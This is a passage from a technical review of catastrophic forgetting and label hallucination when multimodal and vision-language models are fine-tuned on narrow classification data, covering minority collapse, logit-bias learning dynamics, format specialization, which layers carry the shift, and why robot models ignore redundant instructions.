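Text matching is less useful for the model trained on CIFAR-10. If that model only ever gives ten different replies, they can match at most ten of miniImageNet's 100 classes, so even perfect recognition would score about 10 percent. Its score of 6.79 percent after three epochs of LoRA may therefore not reflect a severe loss of recognition. The model trained on CIFAR-100 has more labels available, and 41.06 percent of its replies to CIFAR-10 images were nearest to the correct class, whereas GPT-3.5 had accepted only 2.47 percent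 as correct. The model's wrong labels were evidently related to the right ones much more often than they would be by chance.

### Minority collapse

Zhai and colleagues based their prediction of forgetting on a theory in which the network loses the ability to tell the missing classes apart. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers trained on many images of some classes and few of others. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. The earlier layers turn an image into a feature vector $h$, and the score of class $k$ is the dot product $w_k \cdot h$.

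A deep network is too complicated to analyse directly, so Fang and colleagues kept only the last layer. They treated the feature vectors as numbers that training could set freely, subject to a limit on their average size and on that of the weight vectors. Let each common class have $n_A$ images and each rare class $n_B$. They proved that, at the best possible solution, any two rare classes $k$ and $k'$ satisfy

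$$w_k - w_{k'} \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \frac{n_A}{n_B} \to \infty$$

When the rare classes' vectors are equal, those classes get equal scores for every image, so the classifier can't choose between them. This minority collapse happens because the common classes contribute nearly all of the training loss. With limited weights, the loss is lowest when the common classes' vectors are spread apart, even if the rare classes' vectors end up together.

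In practice the collapse happens at finite imbalance. Fang and colleagues trained standard image networks for 350 epochs and found that the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrank to zero once the imbalance ratio was high enough. In another experiment they kept five or six images of each rare class and increased the number of images in the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes had fallen, even though their training images were the same.

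Zhai and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning by counting a class missing from the new data as a rare class with zero images, which makes the ratio infinite. They extend the argument to language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a class. They test the prediction on two kinds of image model.

The first model was ResNet18, a conventional classifier. The researchers trained it on half of a dataset's classes for 100 epochs, then on the other half for another 100. During the second stage, accuracy on the original half quickly fell to zero on all four datasets, even for images the network had trained on. Replacing the last layer before the second stage helped slightly, and restarting the optimizer made no difference.

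CLIP's results were more varied. After 15 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 had dropped from 76.05 to 11.04 percent. But after 15 epochs on miniImageNet, it still classified 87.18 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, down from 95.36 percent. If it could no longer tell the CIFAR-10 classes apart, it would have scored about 10 percent.

Minority collapse and a score bonus for the new classes both predict the ResNet result. If every new class outscores every old one, accuracy on the old classes is zero even if the network can still tell the old classes apart. Zhai and colleagues report accuracy for this test but not the angles between the weight vectors, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

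The theory fits LLaVA poorly. Projector-only training on MNIST ruined its accuracy on CIFAR-10 without changing the language model's output vectors, so those vectors can't have merged. The LoRA runs did change the language model, but they lasted only three epochs, and the theory describes the best possible solution after very long training. The fine-tuned model's replies also matched the correct CIFAR-10 class 62 percent of the time, so it could still distinguish the names of objects.

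Minority collapse also describes how the missing classes relate to each other. It doesn't predict which trained label the model will give an image of a missing class, so it can't explain why the model labels bulldogs as dogs and carriers as ships.

### What a constant correction recovers in image classifiers

Researchers have tested the idea of a bonus more directly on image classifiers, where they can read and adjust each class's score. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that already recognised a full set of classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style of image, such as sketches. When they tested the classifiers on all the classes, accuracy dropped sharply on the absent classes, those missing from the fine-tuning data.

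They split the probability of an absent class $c$ for an image $x$ into two factors:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x) \times p(c \mid \text{absent}, x)$$

Here $p(\text{absent} \mid x)$ is the total probability of all absent classes, and the other factor is the share of that total assigned to $c$. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the total, but when Mai and colleagues restricted the classifier to absent classes, its accuracy stayed the same or improved.

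They then added one constant to the logits of all the absent classes. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting that constant from the logits of all the trained classes. To choose the constant without any images of absent classes, they treated some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and looked for a value that balanced accuracy between those classes and the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three benchmarks.

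| Benchmark | Absent classes: before fine-tuning | After | With the constant | Trained classes: after fine-tuning | With the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 23.8 | 3.5 | 54.0 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
| VTAB | 57.4 | 39.1 | 67.8 | 86.4 | 47.1 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 88.3 | 82.3 |

A correction consisting of one number cannot restore forgotten knowledge, so the classifiers must have retained what they needed to recognise the absent classes. The correction also reduced accuracy on the trained classes, especially on VTAB, where they lost more accuracy than the absent classes gained.

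The image features had improved too. Mai and colleagues averaged the feature vectors of each class and assigned every test image to the nearest average, which bypasses the last layer. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, accuracy on absent classes by this method rose from 32.5 percent before fine-tuning to 50.5 percent after.

They also looked at why the absent classes stay distinct from one another. An absent class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so training only pushes its weight vector in a direction that lowers its score. That direction is nearly the same for all the absent classes, so their scores fall together and the differences between them persist. This resembles the common bonus in the invented example, except that the absent classes' scores fall instead of the trained classes' scores rising.

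These results were worse when the trained classes were few or all of one kind, such as dogs. A poorly chosen learning rate did damage the classifier when training used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Language models are usually trained with optimizers of this type.

Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, also describe the relations among untrained classes as largely stable. They studied CLIP-type models fine-tuned by methods that change few parameters, and they argue that such training mainly alters the directions that separate the trained classes. However, their derivation partly assumes this result, because it starts by treating the effects of fine-tuning on untrained classes as small.

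Tian and colleagues trace many errors on unseen classes to preferences from the original training. For example, a model may often mistake class A for class B but rarely B for A. They estimated these preferences by giving the model an average of all the training images and a prompt that names no class. Among the most lopsided confusions, the estimated preference matched the direction of the error 79.7 percent of the time. Using the estimates to correct doubtful predictions raised average accuracy on unseen classes by about one point. In LLaVA, too, a preference from before fine-tuning for some words over others could influence which trained label the model gives, along with what the image shows.

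### Fine-tuning the vision encoder can damage the features

Other studies have found damage to image features. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, 2023) reports that most methods of fine-tuning a whole model greatly reduce its ability to recognise concepts outside the new task. Keeping the features close to their original values made this decline smaller, which suggests that changes in the features contributed to it.

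Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, measured this loss in CLIP after training it on satellite images of land use. Full fine-tuning of the image encoder preserved 41.2 percent of the model's original accuracy on CIFAR-100, while LoRA preserved 86.4 percent. Accuracy on the satellite task was similar, at 97.2 percent with full fine-tuning and 95.2 percent with LoRA.

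In Xia's CIFAR-100 test, CLIP could choose only from the CIFAR-100 class names, so it couldn't answer with a satellite label. A bonus for trained labels therefore can't explain the result. The features themselves must have become less useful for telling everyday objects apart. Across 48 training runs, models whose features changed less tended to keep more of their accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models.

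The test images probably explain the difference from Mai and colleagues' findings. Their absent classes shared the style of the trained ones, so features learned from half of the sketches could help with the other half. Satellite images have much less in common with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-100.

Zhai and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen in their LLaVA models, so the damage that Xia measured could not occur there. A developer who also trains the encoder may get a model that strongly prefers trained labels and has poorer features for choosing between them.

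### How far the classifier results apply to text generators

Fang, Mai, Tian, Xia and their colleagues all worked with conventional or CLIP-type classifiers, which give each class a single score. A multimodal model writes a label as a series of tokens, some of which may also appear in other labels. It could also write any other sentence instead of a trained label, so there is no short list of absent classes whose scores one could raise by a constant.

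The closest equivalent of Mai and colleagues' test would be to compute the probability a fine-tuned multimodal model gives to each untrained class name and check whether the correct one still ranks highest among them. Zhai and colleagues did not run this test on LLaVA. Their evidence that the image information survives fine-tuning comes from the wording of the replies and is strongest for the models trained on digits.

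Zhu and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-OneVision, a newer text generator. They trained parts of its language model to count objects and then asked it for captions. One caption read, "There are 2 photos in the photo." They observed that the model still recognised objects and their relationships but described them as a count. In another copy, they fine-tuned only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. That copy also learned to count, but it still wrote detailed captions.

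## How training raises the probability of the trained labels everywhere

A common bonus for the trained labels would explain most of LLaVA's wrong answers, but the training objective does not require one. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of each training image's own label, and a model trained on handwritten digits never receives a photograph of an airplane labelled "8". The bonus can still arise because the model uses the same weights for every input. A training step that makes "8" more probable for one image also changes the scores for other images, by an amount that can be calculated in a simplified model.

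### The effect of one training step on another image

Before writing each token, the language model combines the image, the question and the words so far into one vector, the hidden state $h$. The output matrix turns this vector into logits. It has one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the logit of that token is the dot product

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h$$

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calculates how single training steps change a model's predictions. To simplify the calculation, Ren assumes that training changes only the output matrix, so each input's hidden state stays the same.

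Let a training record have the hidden state $h_u$ and the correct token $y$, and let $p_v(u)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ there. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_y(u)$ with respect to the row $w_v$ is $(p_v(u) - 1)\,h_u$ for the correct token and $p_v(u)\,h_u$ for any other. Gradient descent moves each row a short way in the opposite direction:

$$w_v \leftarrow w_v + \eta\,\big(1[v=y] - p_v(u)\big)\,h_u$$

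Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $1[v=y]$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

Now take any other input, with the hidden state $h_o$. Its logit for token $v$ is $w_v \cdot h_o$, so the step has changed it by

$$\Delta z_v(o) = \eta\,(h_o \cdot h_u)\,\big(1[v=y] - p_v(u)\big)$$

If the dot product of the two hidden states is positive, the logit of the training record's label also rises on the other input, regardless of the correct answer for that input. The logits of all other tokens fall, each in proportion to its probability on the training record. If the dot product is zero, the step has no effect on the other input.

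### What all the training records have in common

A training step on one record raises the probability of one label. To see the effect on a whole set of labels, suppose a batch has one record for each of $K$ trained labels. Let $m$ be the average of their hidden states, which is the part the records share. The hidden state of the record with label $v$ is then $m + d_v$, where $d_v$ is the part specific to that record's image. The $d_v$ sum to zero because $m$ is the average.

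Assume also that every trained label starts with the same probability $p$ on every record, and that any other token $v$ has the same probability $p_v$ on each of them. Adding up the $K$ changes gives, for a trained label,

$$\Delta z_v(o) = \eta\,(1 - Kp)\,(h_o \cdot m) + \eta\,(h_o \cdot d_v)$$

and for any other token

$$\Delta z_v(o) = -\eta\,K p_v\,(h_o \cdot m)$$

The term with $m$ is the same for all the trained labels, so it raises all their scores equally. The term with $d_v$ varies between labels and sums to zero over the set, so it can only raise some trained labels' scores relative to others.

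A small invented example shows the two terms at work. Let each hidden state have two numbers, one for what the records have in common and one for what the image shows. A training picture of a cat has the hidden state (4, 1) and one of a dog has (4, −1). The other input is a photograph of a wolf, with the hidden state (3, −1). On both training records "cat" and "dog" start with a probability of 0.01 each and "wolf" with 0.02, and the learning rate is 0.1. The logits for the wolf photograph then change as follows:

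| Token | Change from the cat record | Change from the dog record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +1.089 | −0.013 | +1.076 |
| dog | −0.011 | +1.287 | +1.276 |
| wolf | −0.022 | −0.026 | −0.048 |

The shared part raises "cat" and "dog" by 1.176 each. The image-specific part then adds 0.1 to "dog" and subtracts 0.1 from "cat", because the wolf's second number has the same sign as the dog's. After more such steps, "dog" can overtake "wolf", although no training record involved a wolf. LLaVA's answers about French bulldogs and aircraft carriers followed this pattern.

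In LLaVA's fine-tuning data, the shared part is probably large because every record has the same wording up to the class name. The hidden states at that point should therefore have much in common whatever the image shows. According to the formula, training raises the trained labels' probability on other inputs most where the model has reached a similar point in a sentence. Explaining the airplane reply requires this dependence on position. However, Zhai and colleagues did not examine LLaVA's hidden states, so this is an inference from the formula.

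The factor $1 - Kp$ determines when the bonus stops growing, where $Kp$ is the total probability of the trained labels on the training records. At first $Kp$ is close to zero and the bonus grows quickly. Once $Kp$ is close to one, the shared term vanishes and only the image-specific term is left to learn from. By then the bonus also applies to other inputs, and no record in the fine-tuning data would remove it.

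The same argument applies to unbalanced datasets. If label $v$ has $n_v$ of the $N$ records, the shared term becomes $\eta\,(n_v - Np_v)(h_o \cdot m)$, so a label gains until its probability matches its share of the data. More common labels should therefore end up with a larger bonus. The datasets that Zhai and colleagues used are balanced or nearly so, which makes this hard to check.

### From the simplified model to a whole network

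Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout the network, and the hidden states change with them. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for this general case. For a small learning rate, a step on the input $x_u$ with the label $y_u$ changes the log-probabilities for another input $x_o$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

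$\mathcal{G}$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus the label, written as a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The last factor of the simplified formula is $-\mathcal{G}$. $\mathcal{K}$ replaces the dot product of hidden states and measures how much the logits for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits to changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the weighted average of the logit changes. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so the bonus has an effect only because most of the vocabulary doesn't receive it.

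Ren demonstrates the formula on a small classifier of handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, with the learning rate set high to make the effect visible, the classifier gave "4" a higher probability when shown a 9. Its prediction for a 0 hardly changed, because a 0 looks much less like a 4. Over longer training, roughly the same digits continued to influence each other most, so these small effects accumulated.

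They faded near the end of training. One likely reason is that the training set also contained thousands of nines labelled "9", and each training step on a nine lowered the probability of "4" again. A narrow fine-tuning dataset has no examples that would correct the model in this way on images outside the dataset.

### Answers to one question given to another

Ren and Sutherland suggest that a similar effect causes some hallucinations in text-only models, where a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. To look for this effect, they fine-tuned several models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with answers. During training, they recorded the probability each model assigned to various replies to 500 of these questions.

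The probability of the correct answer rose throughout training. The probability of rephrased versions rose at first, then fell because the exact wording took up more of the total probability. Versions with the words in random order became steadily less likely. The probability of replying with the correct answer to a different training question also kept rising, but more slowly than that of the right answer.

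Ren gives two reasons why the mismatched answer becomes more likely. It resembles the right answer in style, so each training step on the right answer raises its probability a little. Other steps teach it as the answer to its own question, which also raises its probability as an answer to this one. A rephrased answer doesn't get this second increase because it is not in the training data. The second increase should be larger the more the two questions have in common.

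Fine-tuning on class labels creates extreme conditions for this effect. The CIFAR-10 records all ask the same question, and "cat" is the correct answer to 5,000 of them. The 5,000 records that show dogs lower the probability of "cat" for similar pictures, but no records lower it for pictures of handwritten digits. However, the experiment measured the probability of answers taken from other training questions, and it used questions from the training set. These mismatched answers started out extremely improbable, so a steady rise does not mean that the models ever wrote them. Ren calls the link to hallucination hypothetical.

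*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studies text-only models fine-tuned to answer factual questions. It proves, for a simplified model, that training on little-known facts can teach the model to ignore the name of the person or thing asked about and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it has the relevant knowledge. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, training on little-known facts also led to less accurate answers than training on well-known ones. The generic answer corresponds to the shared part of the records, which the model can learn without telling one subject from another, even when the specific part of each record is hard to use.

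The same decomposition works for models that take images. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses it to trace how one update changes a vision-language model's confidence on another example. However, the paper studies preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the problem comes from lowering the worse answer's probability too strongly.

### The format comes before the task

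If the shared part dominates as much as the arithmetic suggests, a model should learn which answers are in use before it learns which answer fits which input. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, observed this when they fine-tuned mT5, a text-only model with 13 billion weights, on the RTE dataset. In RTE, the model reads two sentences and answers "True" if one follows from the other and "False" if not.

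During training they also gave it trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt to show what an answer should look like. After 300 training steps, 90 percent of its replies were "True" or "False". When they asked for translations from English to German, more than 99 percent of its replies were "True" or "False" after 500 steps. In another test, they asked the model to summarise a report of Lewis Hamilton's win at the Italian Grand Prix, and it replied only "True".

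Wang and colleagues call this format specialization, in which the model learns to answer in the format of the fine-tuning data regardless of the prompt. They use "format" for anything the training answers share, such as language, length, punctuation and capitalization. A closed set of labels is an especially narrow format.

To find out when the model learned the format, they made a second version of the dataset with the answers shuffled. The shuffled answers were still all "True" or "False" but no longer had anything to do with the sentences, so the model could learn only the format from them. They then calculated the gradient on the same sentences with the real answers and with the shuffled ones, and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

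At step 0 the cosine was close to 1, so the first update would have been almost the same if the answers had been random. By step 400, when nearly all the trivia replies were "True" or "False", the cosine had dropped to about 0.2.

The simplified model gives the same sequence. Shuffling the labels removes the image-specific term on average and leaves the shared one. In the cat and dog example, the cosine between the real update and the average shuffled update is about 0.97 at the start. When "cat" and "dog" together hold all the probability on the training records, the shared term is zero and the real update contains only the image-specific term, which distinguishes the two animals. Wang and colleagues took their gradients from weights inside the network, not from the output matrix, so their results did not have to match the simplified model's.

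Their measurements also suggest that a few hundred steps may have been enough to damage LLaVA, whose LoRA versions had lost nearly all their accuracy on most other datasets after one epoch. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found a similar contrast in text models trained on documents from one field. The models became strongly biased towards the topics and style of those documents but learned their facts slowly.

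### Format specialization in multimodal models

Fine-tuning can make multimodal models repeat phrases as well as labels from their training data. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), researchers trained a model on captions for images that contain writing. Afterwards it tended to describe objects as having a certain word on them, a phrase common in the training captions, even when the picture contained no writing. Its descriptions were otherwise roughly correct. LLaVA made a similar error when it supplied a digit.

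The change can be superficial. *SAME* (2026) trains a multimodal model on a series of tasks and tests it on science questions after each. Its accuracy on them fell sharply when it learned to read text in images, recovered when it learned to name ImageNet classes, and fell again after a later task with photographs. The ImageNet task doesn't teach science, but its labels begin with capital letters, as the expected answers to the science questions do. The answers in the later photograph task are mostly in lower case. *SAME* attributes these changes in accuracy to capitalization, because each task shifted the model towards its own use of capitals and the marking of the science test was sensitive to it.

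*SEFE* (2025) therefore separates superficial forgetting, where the style of the answer is wrong, from essential forgetting, where the style is right but the content is wrong. Measuring the loss of knowledge requires correcting the style first. *SEFE* attributes superficial forgetting mainly to using a single question format for each task, and LLaVA's fine-tuning records had exactly one format.

A hallucinated label can be wrong only in format, as when the model answers "dog" for a French bulldog, or in both format and content, as when it answers "butterfly" for an airplane.

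### Measuring the shift in captions

Zhu and colleagues measured how much more probable the trained answers become after fine-tuning, and whether this increase grows in step with the loss of other abilities. The model's replies alone show only that the trained answers have become more probable. The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects, with answers of the form "There are [number] [objects] in this image", then checked how much more probable numbers became when the model described other pictures.

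Their measure is the numeric-token bias. They chose a set $C$ of 38 tokens, made up of the digits from 0 to 9 and common number words such as "two" and "Twenty", and a fixed set $B$ of 100 pictures. For each picture $I$ the model writes a caption $\hat{y}$, always taking its most probable next token. Then

$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{I \in B} \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \max_{c \in C}\; p(c \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I)$$

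The measure is the probability of the most likely number at each position $j$, whether or not the model writes it, averaged over the caption and then over the pictures. For example, a four-token caption with values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01 would average 0.01, while "There are 2 boots", with values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.97 and 0.00, would average 0.28.

The measure can detect a shift before the generated text changes, because a number can become ten times as likely without becoming the most likely token. It is above zero even for a model that doesn't hallucinate labels, since some pictures do show two dogs.

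When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model, the numeric-token bias and the number of captions that counted objects instead of describing the image both rose steeply. The caption that counted "2 photos in the photo" came from a model in which they had trained only part of each layer. For a picture of a bed, the original model wrote "A white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows." After training on the counting task, it wrote "There is 1 pillows in this image."

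Versions of the model with a higher numeric-token bias also tended to lose more accuracy on eight general benchmarks that were not part of the training, including ones on diagrams, charts, documents and science questions. The rank correlation between the bias and the loss of accuracy was 0.84, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

That figure needs some care because it pools successive checkpoints from a handful of training runs, and any two quantities that grow with training will correlate. Two further results make a coincidence less likely. Zhu and colleagues report that they predicted the rise in number tokens before measuring it, after noticing that lost abilities sometimes came back. The bias also fell again when the abilities returned.

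### Abilities that return after training on something else

The return happened when Zhu and colleagues trained the model on a series of tasks that included counting. After the counting task, the fully trained model's average score on the eight benchmarks dropped from 0.76 to 0.63. They then trained it to answer questions about medical images, and the score rose to 0.74. The medical data did not include the benchmark tasks, so it can hardly have taught the model to read charts and documents again.

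The bias toward number tokens rose and fell at the same points. Training on the counting data had made numbers more probable everywhere, and training on the medical dataset, whose answers are mostly words, made them less probable everywhere. The model again captioned the bed "A white bed with a tan headboard." When the tasks came in a different order, the model recovered after learning to identify birds.

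About six sevenths of the drop was reversible in this way. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical task caused the rest by introducing a milder shift of its own, but they did not measure one. Some real loss of ability could also explain the remaining drop.

How much a task harmed other abilities also depended little on how much the model learned from it. In separate runs, training the language model to identify birds raised its score on that task by 40.0 points without lowering its performance on the eight benchmarks. Training it to count raised its counting score by only 16.3 points and lowered its benchmark performance by 7.7. Training it to read clocks, the other task with numbers for answers, caused the next largest drop, 4.6 points.

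The bird task was harmless, perhaps because it was a multiple-choice test in which the model answered with the letter of one of 32 options. Several of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests too, so a preference for letters would do little damage there. Because the model was trained to answer with letters, these runs can't show whether a model trained to write the names of birds would start to name those birds in other pictures.

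### Which parts of the language model carry the shift

The output matrix stayed frozen in these experiments, so the simplified model can't describe them exactly. The shift must come from changes to the hidden states. Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of the network separately to find where it arises.

Each layer of the language model has two parts. One is attention, where four matrices called projections determine which information it gathers from other positions and passes on. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position by itself:

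$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Earlier research on text models suggests that $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ detect patterns in the input, while $W_{\text{down}}$ adds a corresponding vector to the hidden state, which makes certain tokens more probable.

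A step on $W_{\text{down}}$ has much the same effect as a step on the output matrix. Let $a$ be the vector that $W_{\text{down}}$ receives. For the last layer, if one leaves aside a final rescaling of the hidden state, the change in a logit on another input is

$$\Delta z_v(o) = \eta\,(a_o \cdot a_u)\; w_v \cdot \Big(w_y - \sum_k p_k(u)\,w_k\Big)$$

The dot product of the two inputs again determines how much a training step on one affects the other, but a token's score now rises if its row in the output matrix resembles the correct token's row. Training on "2" could therefore also raise the scores of "two" and "3".

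Zhu and colleagues trained each part on five tasks in sequence: birds, counting, medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. The gain in the table is the average improvement on each task right after training on it, from a baseline of 43.9 percent. The last column is the change on the eight other benchmarks after all five tasks, from a baseline of 76.4 percent. Both are in percentage points and averaged over three task orders.

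| Part trained | Gain on the trained tasks | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP without $W_{\text{down}}$ | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Training only the attention projections gave more than three quarters of the gain from training the whole language model, with almost none of the loss, and the numeric-token bias stayed near its original level. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ while training the rest of the MLP removed most of the harm from training the MLP and hardly any of the benefit, as Zhu and colleagues had predicted would happen if the harm came from what the MLP adds to the hidden state. The bias also stayed low when they trained the whole MLP but used distillation, which penalised changes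 in the model's output probabilities.

The number of trained weights doesn't explain the differences. The attention projections have about 0.8 billion weights and the MLPs have 5.7 billion, but training the MLPs without $W_{\text{down}}$ did little harm even though it involves 3.8 billion weights. Training the vision encoder, which has only 0.4 billion, did considerable harm.

The projector row differs greatly from the 2023 results, in which training LLaVA's projector on MNIST ruined the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues trained their projector for one epoch at a very low learning rate, and the model learned little. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the newer result doesn't prove that training a projector is safe.

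The ranking is the same in other models, but the size of the losses differs. In Qwen2.5-VL, training the whole language model lowered performance on the other benchmarks by 24.6 points, while training the attention projections raised it by 0.6. In LLaVA-NeXT, performance fell by 35.9 points with the whole language model trained and by 7.7 with the attention projections trained.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found similar evidence in text-only models. Freezing some groups of weights let a model learn its task with fewer hallucinations about facts it had known before. The model also learned fewer new facts, but this matters less to someone who only wants to classify images.

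### The depth of the trained layers

Zhu and colleagues passed each layer's output through the output matrix to calculate how much it had changed the logits. Nearly all of the shift came from the last four or five of the 28 layers, where the MLPs often contributed more than twice as much as attention.

The last layers add most of the bias to the logits, but they seem to do so only when the earlier layers change too. Training only the last five of the model's 28 layers taught it little and caused little forgetting. Training only the first 23 taught it about as much as training all 28, and it lost much less on other tasks.

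In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the language model in NVILA-Lite-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, starting with the last four layers and adding four more at a time until they reached the first. One task, the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment, was to name the classes in ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects. Forgetting was worst when training reached the early layers.

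For NVILA-Lite-2B, which has 28 layers, these are the scores in percent. The last column averages six tests of general question answering about images.

| Layers trained | ImageNet-R | Earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 62.3 |
| Last 20 | 92.3 | 21.7 |
| All 28 | 92.3 | 13.8 |

Training the first eight layers as well did not improve the score on ImageNet-R and lowered the score on the earlier tasks by another eight points. After its last 20 layers were trained, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 16.3 to 89.7 percent on ImageNet-R and fell from 61.0 to 29.2 percent on the earlier tasks.

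These results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, because Hwang and colleagues never trained the early layers without the late ones. In both studies the loss was greatest when all the layers could change together. This may be because changes in the early layers make their outputs more similar for different inputs, which would increase the dot products in the formulas above and spread the trained labels further. But Hwang and colleagues cite evidence that the early layers are important for combining the image with the text. Training them may therefore damage the model's use of the image, and the scores alone don't distinguish this damage from a bias towards ImageNet-R labels.

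## Why the model ignores the question

Zhai and colleagues describe their fine-tuned LLaVA models as ignoring the question and writing text related to the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning makes the trained labels more likely whatever the prompt, that increase can outweigh a prompt that asks for something else, but it doesn't explain why the prompt had so little influence.

The training data is part of the explanation. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 records contain the same question, "What is the object in the image?" A model could learn to answer that question and still answer other questions as before, or it could learn to name the class of any image, whatever the question. Both models would give the same answers on every record and have the same training loss, so nothing in the data favours the first over the second.

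Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this in terms of information. They study models that control robots, but the argument is general. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question or instruction, and $a$ the answer or action. The information that $q$ and $a$ share, beyond what the image already provides, is

$$I(q;a \mid v) = H(q \mid v) - H(q \mid a, v) \le H(q \mid v)$$

Here $H(q \mid v)$ is the entropy of the question given the image, which is the uncertainty about the question that remains once the image is known. If every record has the same question, this entropy is zero. The shared information must then be zero too, so using the question can't help a model predict the training answers.

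The questions can differ, as long as the image predicts them. Lian and colleagues note that in many robot datasets, a scene with a cabinet almost always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that each recorded demonstration has many video frames but only one instruction, so the instructions vary much less than the images and actions.

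This argument shows only that training doesn't encourage the model to use the question, not that training discourages it from doing so. A model that followed instructions before fine-tuning could keep following them without increasing its training loss.

### Robot models with predictable instructions

Researchers have tested whether models follow the prompt using robot models, which are multimodal models fine-tuned to produce movements instead of words. These are convenient to test because a tester can change the instruction, leave the scene as it was, and see which task the robot carries out.

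Lian and colleagues first checked how much the instructions mattered for learning the training tasks. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, to train one model on images alone and another on images and instructions. In three of LIBERO's four parts, each scene is paired with one task. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, a scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer can be paired with several tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

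| Part of LIBERO | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The instructions were nearly redundant except in LIBERO-Goal, but this doesn't yet show that a model trained with instructions ignores them. To test this, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in the same scene. In LIBERO-Goal, the model OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97 percent of attempts. In LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects identifies the task, it did so in at most 1 percent and nearly always performed the scene's usual task instead.

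One copy of the model, trained on all four parts, followed the new instruction 98 percent of the time in LIBERO-Goal and never in LIBERO-Object, so the difference wasn't due to separate training.

Replacing the instruction with a meaningless one may make little difference. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still reached for the salad dressing. The model may nonetheless process the text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the late layers of several robot models could identify the type of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy, although the prompt hardly affected the models' behaviour.

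A redundant instruction doesn't always lose its influence. Xie and Alanwar repeated the LIBERO-Object test with a different model, $\pi_{0.5}$, which carried out the new instruction in 28 percent of attempts, the scene's usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. The instruction still affected this model's behaviour, though often not in a useful way.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create the problem deliberately. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so the square alone was enough to identify the task. But when the square and the instruction conflicted, the model followed the instruction in 92 percent of attempts, about as often as a model trained without squares. They explain that OpenVLA could already respond to instructions, which was enough to fit the training data, so it never learned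 to use the square.

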